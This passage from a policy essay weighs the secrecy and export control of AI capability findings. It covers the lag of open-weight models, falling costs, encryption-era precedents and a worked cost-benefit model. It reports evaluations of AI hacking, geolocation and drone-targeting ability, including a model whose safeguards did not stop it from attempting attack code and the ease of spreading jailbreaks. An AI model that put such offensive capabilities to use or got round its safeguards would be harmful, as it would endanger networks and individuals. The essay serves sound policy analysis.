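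Jailbreaks are similar if the developer can still change the safeguards, but nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. There may also be little to hide, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or break into networks when the two governments tested it.

### How close are the open-weight models?

A secret about what closed models can do loses much of its value once an open-weight model can do the same. To estimate how long that takes, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) checks when a closed model first reached each new open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks the models can handle. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight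 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the lag in hacking ability.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | How far behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
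| Mozilla | Length of task | The best available | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla's figure is close to Epoch AI's, even though Mozilla campaigns for open models and might be expected to favour a small gap. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for hacking during most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. It also grows between open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

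These lags can hide large differences in particular abilities. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, while those models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The most serious outcome in that benchmark is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

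Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had nobody defending it and the model started with access, so this shows only that it can attack small, badly protected organisations. In July 2026, officials had reason to hide how a frontier model writes its most serious attacks, but not to hide the fact that AI can attack a weak network by itself.

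The gap varied just as much in Anthropic's tests. Half of Kimi K3's estimates of where tweet authors lived were within 26.4 kilometres, compared with 20.1 kilometres for Mythos Preview, the best model. But when models wrote software to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle, Kimi K3's drone hit the target on 1.6 per cent of launches, and Claude Opus 5's hit it on 20 per cent.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case a government that tests models before release could have a longer lead than the table suggests. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The newest scores measure general ability rather than hacking, so Kimi K3.1 Pro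 might be two months behind at most things and much further behind at writing attack code.

### How fast does an ability become cheap?

Attackers who can get a capable model still have to pay to run it, but that cost is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

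The cost of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by about 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent two years later. If hacking followed the same pattern, an attack that cost $10,000 when a model first managed it would cost about $1,200 six months later. Open-weight models also take roughly six months to catch up.

None of the five benchmarks involved hacking, but AISI's prices for hacking tasks allow a rough comparison. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. If prices fell steadily by a factor of 13 a year, they would fall by a factor of 2.4 in four months and 2.9 in five. Opus 4.6 cost about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2, which fits that trend, but Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

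*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a slower decline. Its index tracks posted prices across the whole market, adjusted for quality, and these only halve each year. The average cost of completing a task had stopped falling, because newer models write much more text to reach an answer. The 13-fold fall benefits an attacker who wants last year's ability at the lowest price, but one who always wants the best model may save nothing.

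The cost of breaking 40-bit keys also fell quickly in the 1990s, but that made the encryption the government allowed less secure. Falling AI costs let more people acquire an ability the government worries about.

### Where AI differs from encryption

A programmer with a computer could write encryption software, but training a frontier AI model takes chips that are expensive and hard to get. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of running models for customers. It also estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee. Control is therefore more feasible for AI than it was for encryption, because few organisations could independently build a model that matches Mythos, and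 governments know who most of them are.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, since a single developer that publishes its model's weights can supply everyone else. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, eleven days after announcing the model. Smugglers also evade chip controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Despite having less computing power, Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the frontier in general ability.

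Developers can withdraw hosted models, as Anthropic did within hours of the June order. This also makes control easier, but only control of the model itself. A customer who had already used Fable 5 to find a flaw in someone's software would still have known about the flaw after the model was switched off.

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. AI hacking ability can also protect people, but it favours defenders less. An intruder may need only one flaw, while a network's owner has to find the serious ones, fix them and get the fixes installed.

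Some abilities are even more one-sided. A person gains little, for example, from a model's ability to work out where they live. Anthropic argues that much of people's protection from such tracing comes from the expense of analysts' time, since the necessary information is often already online. In its tests, a typical file of simulated social media posts was 37,000 words long, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview fully analysed such a file in about 11 minutes.

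This is a good reason to restrict the ability and the best methods for bringing it out, but a weaker reason to hide the findings, because people can act on a warning about what they post. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the Twitter users within a kilometre of home, and 95 of them had revealed where they lived by naming a dormitory, a street or a similar place.

In the 1990s officials mostly feared that encryption would gradually reduce the intelligence they could gather. With AI they also fear a single disaster, such as an attack with an engineered virus, that could do more harm than years of ordinary hacking. Even a small reduction in the chance of such an attack might outweigh many modest benefits of openness. But testers who work in secret may miss a dangerous ability, so the size of the possible harm is a reason both to guard dangerous details and to let more people check the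 tests.

The value of delay also differs. The NSA had reason to want strong encryption delayed for as long as possible, since each year of delay kept messages readable for another year. A software flaw needs to stay secret only until most people have installed the fix. Most of the websites exposed to the FREAK flaw in 2015 were safe again within a week. A few weeks of secrecy may therefore help a lot with a flaw that can be fixed quickly, but they help much less against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time.

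### The December warning about encryption

AI companies themselves now hold secrets about encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, NSA and two other US government offices said several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The offices said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat", but NSA still urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch faster to newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and to remove several older methods.

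Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the companies had given their warnings privately. The day after the announcement, Tangermann (2026) noted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no AI company had publicly announced a way to break current public-key encryption, although the article's headline went well beyond what the agencies had said.

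By the four tests, it was reasonable to keep this secret for a time. Only a few companies and agencies seem to have had the details, and recreating them probably takes a very capable model. The holders could keep the details from others, at least until someone else made the same discoveries. Defenders mostly needed to know which methods to stop using, and the NSA told them that without explaining the attacks.

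The secrecy probably can't last, however. The agencies could hardly get people to act without announcing that something had been found, but the announcement gave foreign governments and rival companies a reason to look for it. Replacing encryption throughout a network also takes much longer than installing a patch. According to Sabin, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once AI breakthroughs mature. Switching to better encryption next year won't protect messages that an adversary records this year and later learns to decrypt.

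### When does secrecy do more good than harm?

Suppose evaluators discover a way of prompting AI models that makes them much better at attacking software. To use invented figures, keeping it secret might prevent $10 million of damage a month if no attacker has another source for it. Secrecy would also cause $3 million of damage a month, because defenders couldn't use the technique to find flaws in their own systems.

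In practice some attackers will have another source. If *s* is the share of attackers who don't, secrecy prevents 10*s* units of harm a month, for a net benefit of 10*s* − 3.

| Attackers without another source | Net benefit per month | Net benefit over six months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 units | 30 units |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −2.5 units | −15 units |

Secrecy breaks even when 30 per cent of attackers have no other source for the technique, so it can be worthwhile even if most attackers already know it. If the share is below 30 per cent, secrecy does net harm even if it still stops some attackers.

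The share will usually change over time. Suppose it is 80 per cent for four months, then drops to 5 per cent when a new open-weight model comes with a guide that describes the technique. Secrecy gains 20 units in the first four months and loses 5 in the next two. The net gain is still 15 units, but the evaluators would have done better to publish after the fourth month. If they keep the secret for a year because nobody has to review the decision, the whole gain disappears.

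They could also share the technique with trusted defenders, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to the organisations in Project Glasswing. If that cut the loss to defenders from 3 units a month to 1, secrecy would break even at 10 per cent. The figure would depend on whether the technique leaked from those organisations and on how much protection everyone else went without.

A possible disaster makes the calculation much less certain. If a disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, and secrecy from every attacker would reduce its chance by one in a thousand each month, secrecy would prevent another 10 units of harm a month on average. The break-even share would then fall to 15 per cent, but it would barely move if the reduction were only one in 100,000. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so two sensible officials could agree about everything else and still reach opposite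 conclusions.

The example also treats all attackers alike, although those with another source may be foreign intelligence services that do far more damage than the rest. If 80 per cent of attackers lacked the technique but accounted for only a tenth of the harm, secrecy would prevent 1 unit a month and lose 12 over six months. The example also assumes that the secret doesn't leak, that enforcement costs nothing, and that the evaluators are right about what the technique does.

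The officials would also need to know how many attackers have another source, and attackers have no reason to tell them. The officials could at least test the open-weight models, search public forums and ask outside researchers what they can already do.

### Are controls futile, useful or enforceable?

The futility argument is that restricting something is pointless once adversaries can get it anyway. It applies best to published weights, which "cannot be embargoed like equipment" (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing, for example by removing DeepSeek from Pentagon systems. In June, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5, which supports a similar argument about particular test results.

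The futility argument often treats an ability as either secret or available to everyone. Foreign encryption products existed throughout the 1990s, yet the controls still seem to have slowed ordinary use. An AI model can likewise be available without matching the one a government wants to restrict, as Kimi K3's failure to achieve the most serious exploits showed. In the worked example, the argument holds as long as fewer than 30 per cent of attackers lack another source, so someone has to check the particular ability and attackers in each case.

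Supporters of delay sometimes cite the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, argue that the controls worked overall, although the Soviet Union smuggled in restricted machines throughout. In the best-known case, a Japanese company and a Norwegian company supplied computer-controlled machine tools in the early 1980s and kept the software up to date. The tools helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

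Galeev and Sastry describe CoCom's results as mixed and do not say how long it delayed Soviet computing. They attribute much of its success to conditions that have since disappeared. At the time, the leading technological powers coordinated their controls, the Soviet Union could recruit few foreign experts, and the United States already had the lead. China can now retaliate by withholding minerals that chip-makers need, and it has recruited specialists from the leading foreign semiconductor companies.

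CoCom is also a better precedent for chips than for knowledge. Soviet archives show a truck factory, the state travel agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee competing for the same IBM computer. If they had wanted a file, one smuggled copy could have served them all. Like CoCom, a control on knowledge can leak and still be useful if it delays people who would have done serious harm and gives others time to prepare. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models as a window for defenders with access to the best closed models. But defenders have to use that time, and organisations such as hospitals can't prepare unless someone tells them what attacks to expect.

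Others argue that governments can still enforce a ban through the companies most people depend on. This is more plausible for AI models than it was for PGP, which ran on a home computer. Epoch AI puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so most people who use a large open-weight model rent computing power or pay someone else to run it. A government can order the providers in its own country to stop. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, which suggests there are few enough of them to identify.

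According to Sharma, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Even with a ban, customers could pay the Chinese developers directly, and a criminal group or foreign agency could buy its own chips to run the models. A ban would mostly affect people who obey the law or want convenience, including many defenders. The Chinese government could do more about future models, since it could stop its companies from publishing the weights. Sharma says Beijing is reportedly considering such export controls.

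Enforcement through companies is much less promising for evaluation knowledge. Reading a test report doesn't require a data centre, and a jailbreak may be only a few lines of text. A website could delete a post containing a jailbreak, but anyone who had already read the post could still share the text.
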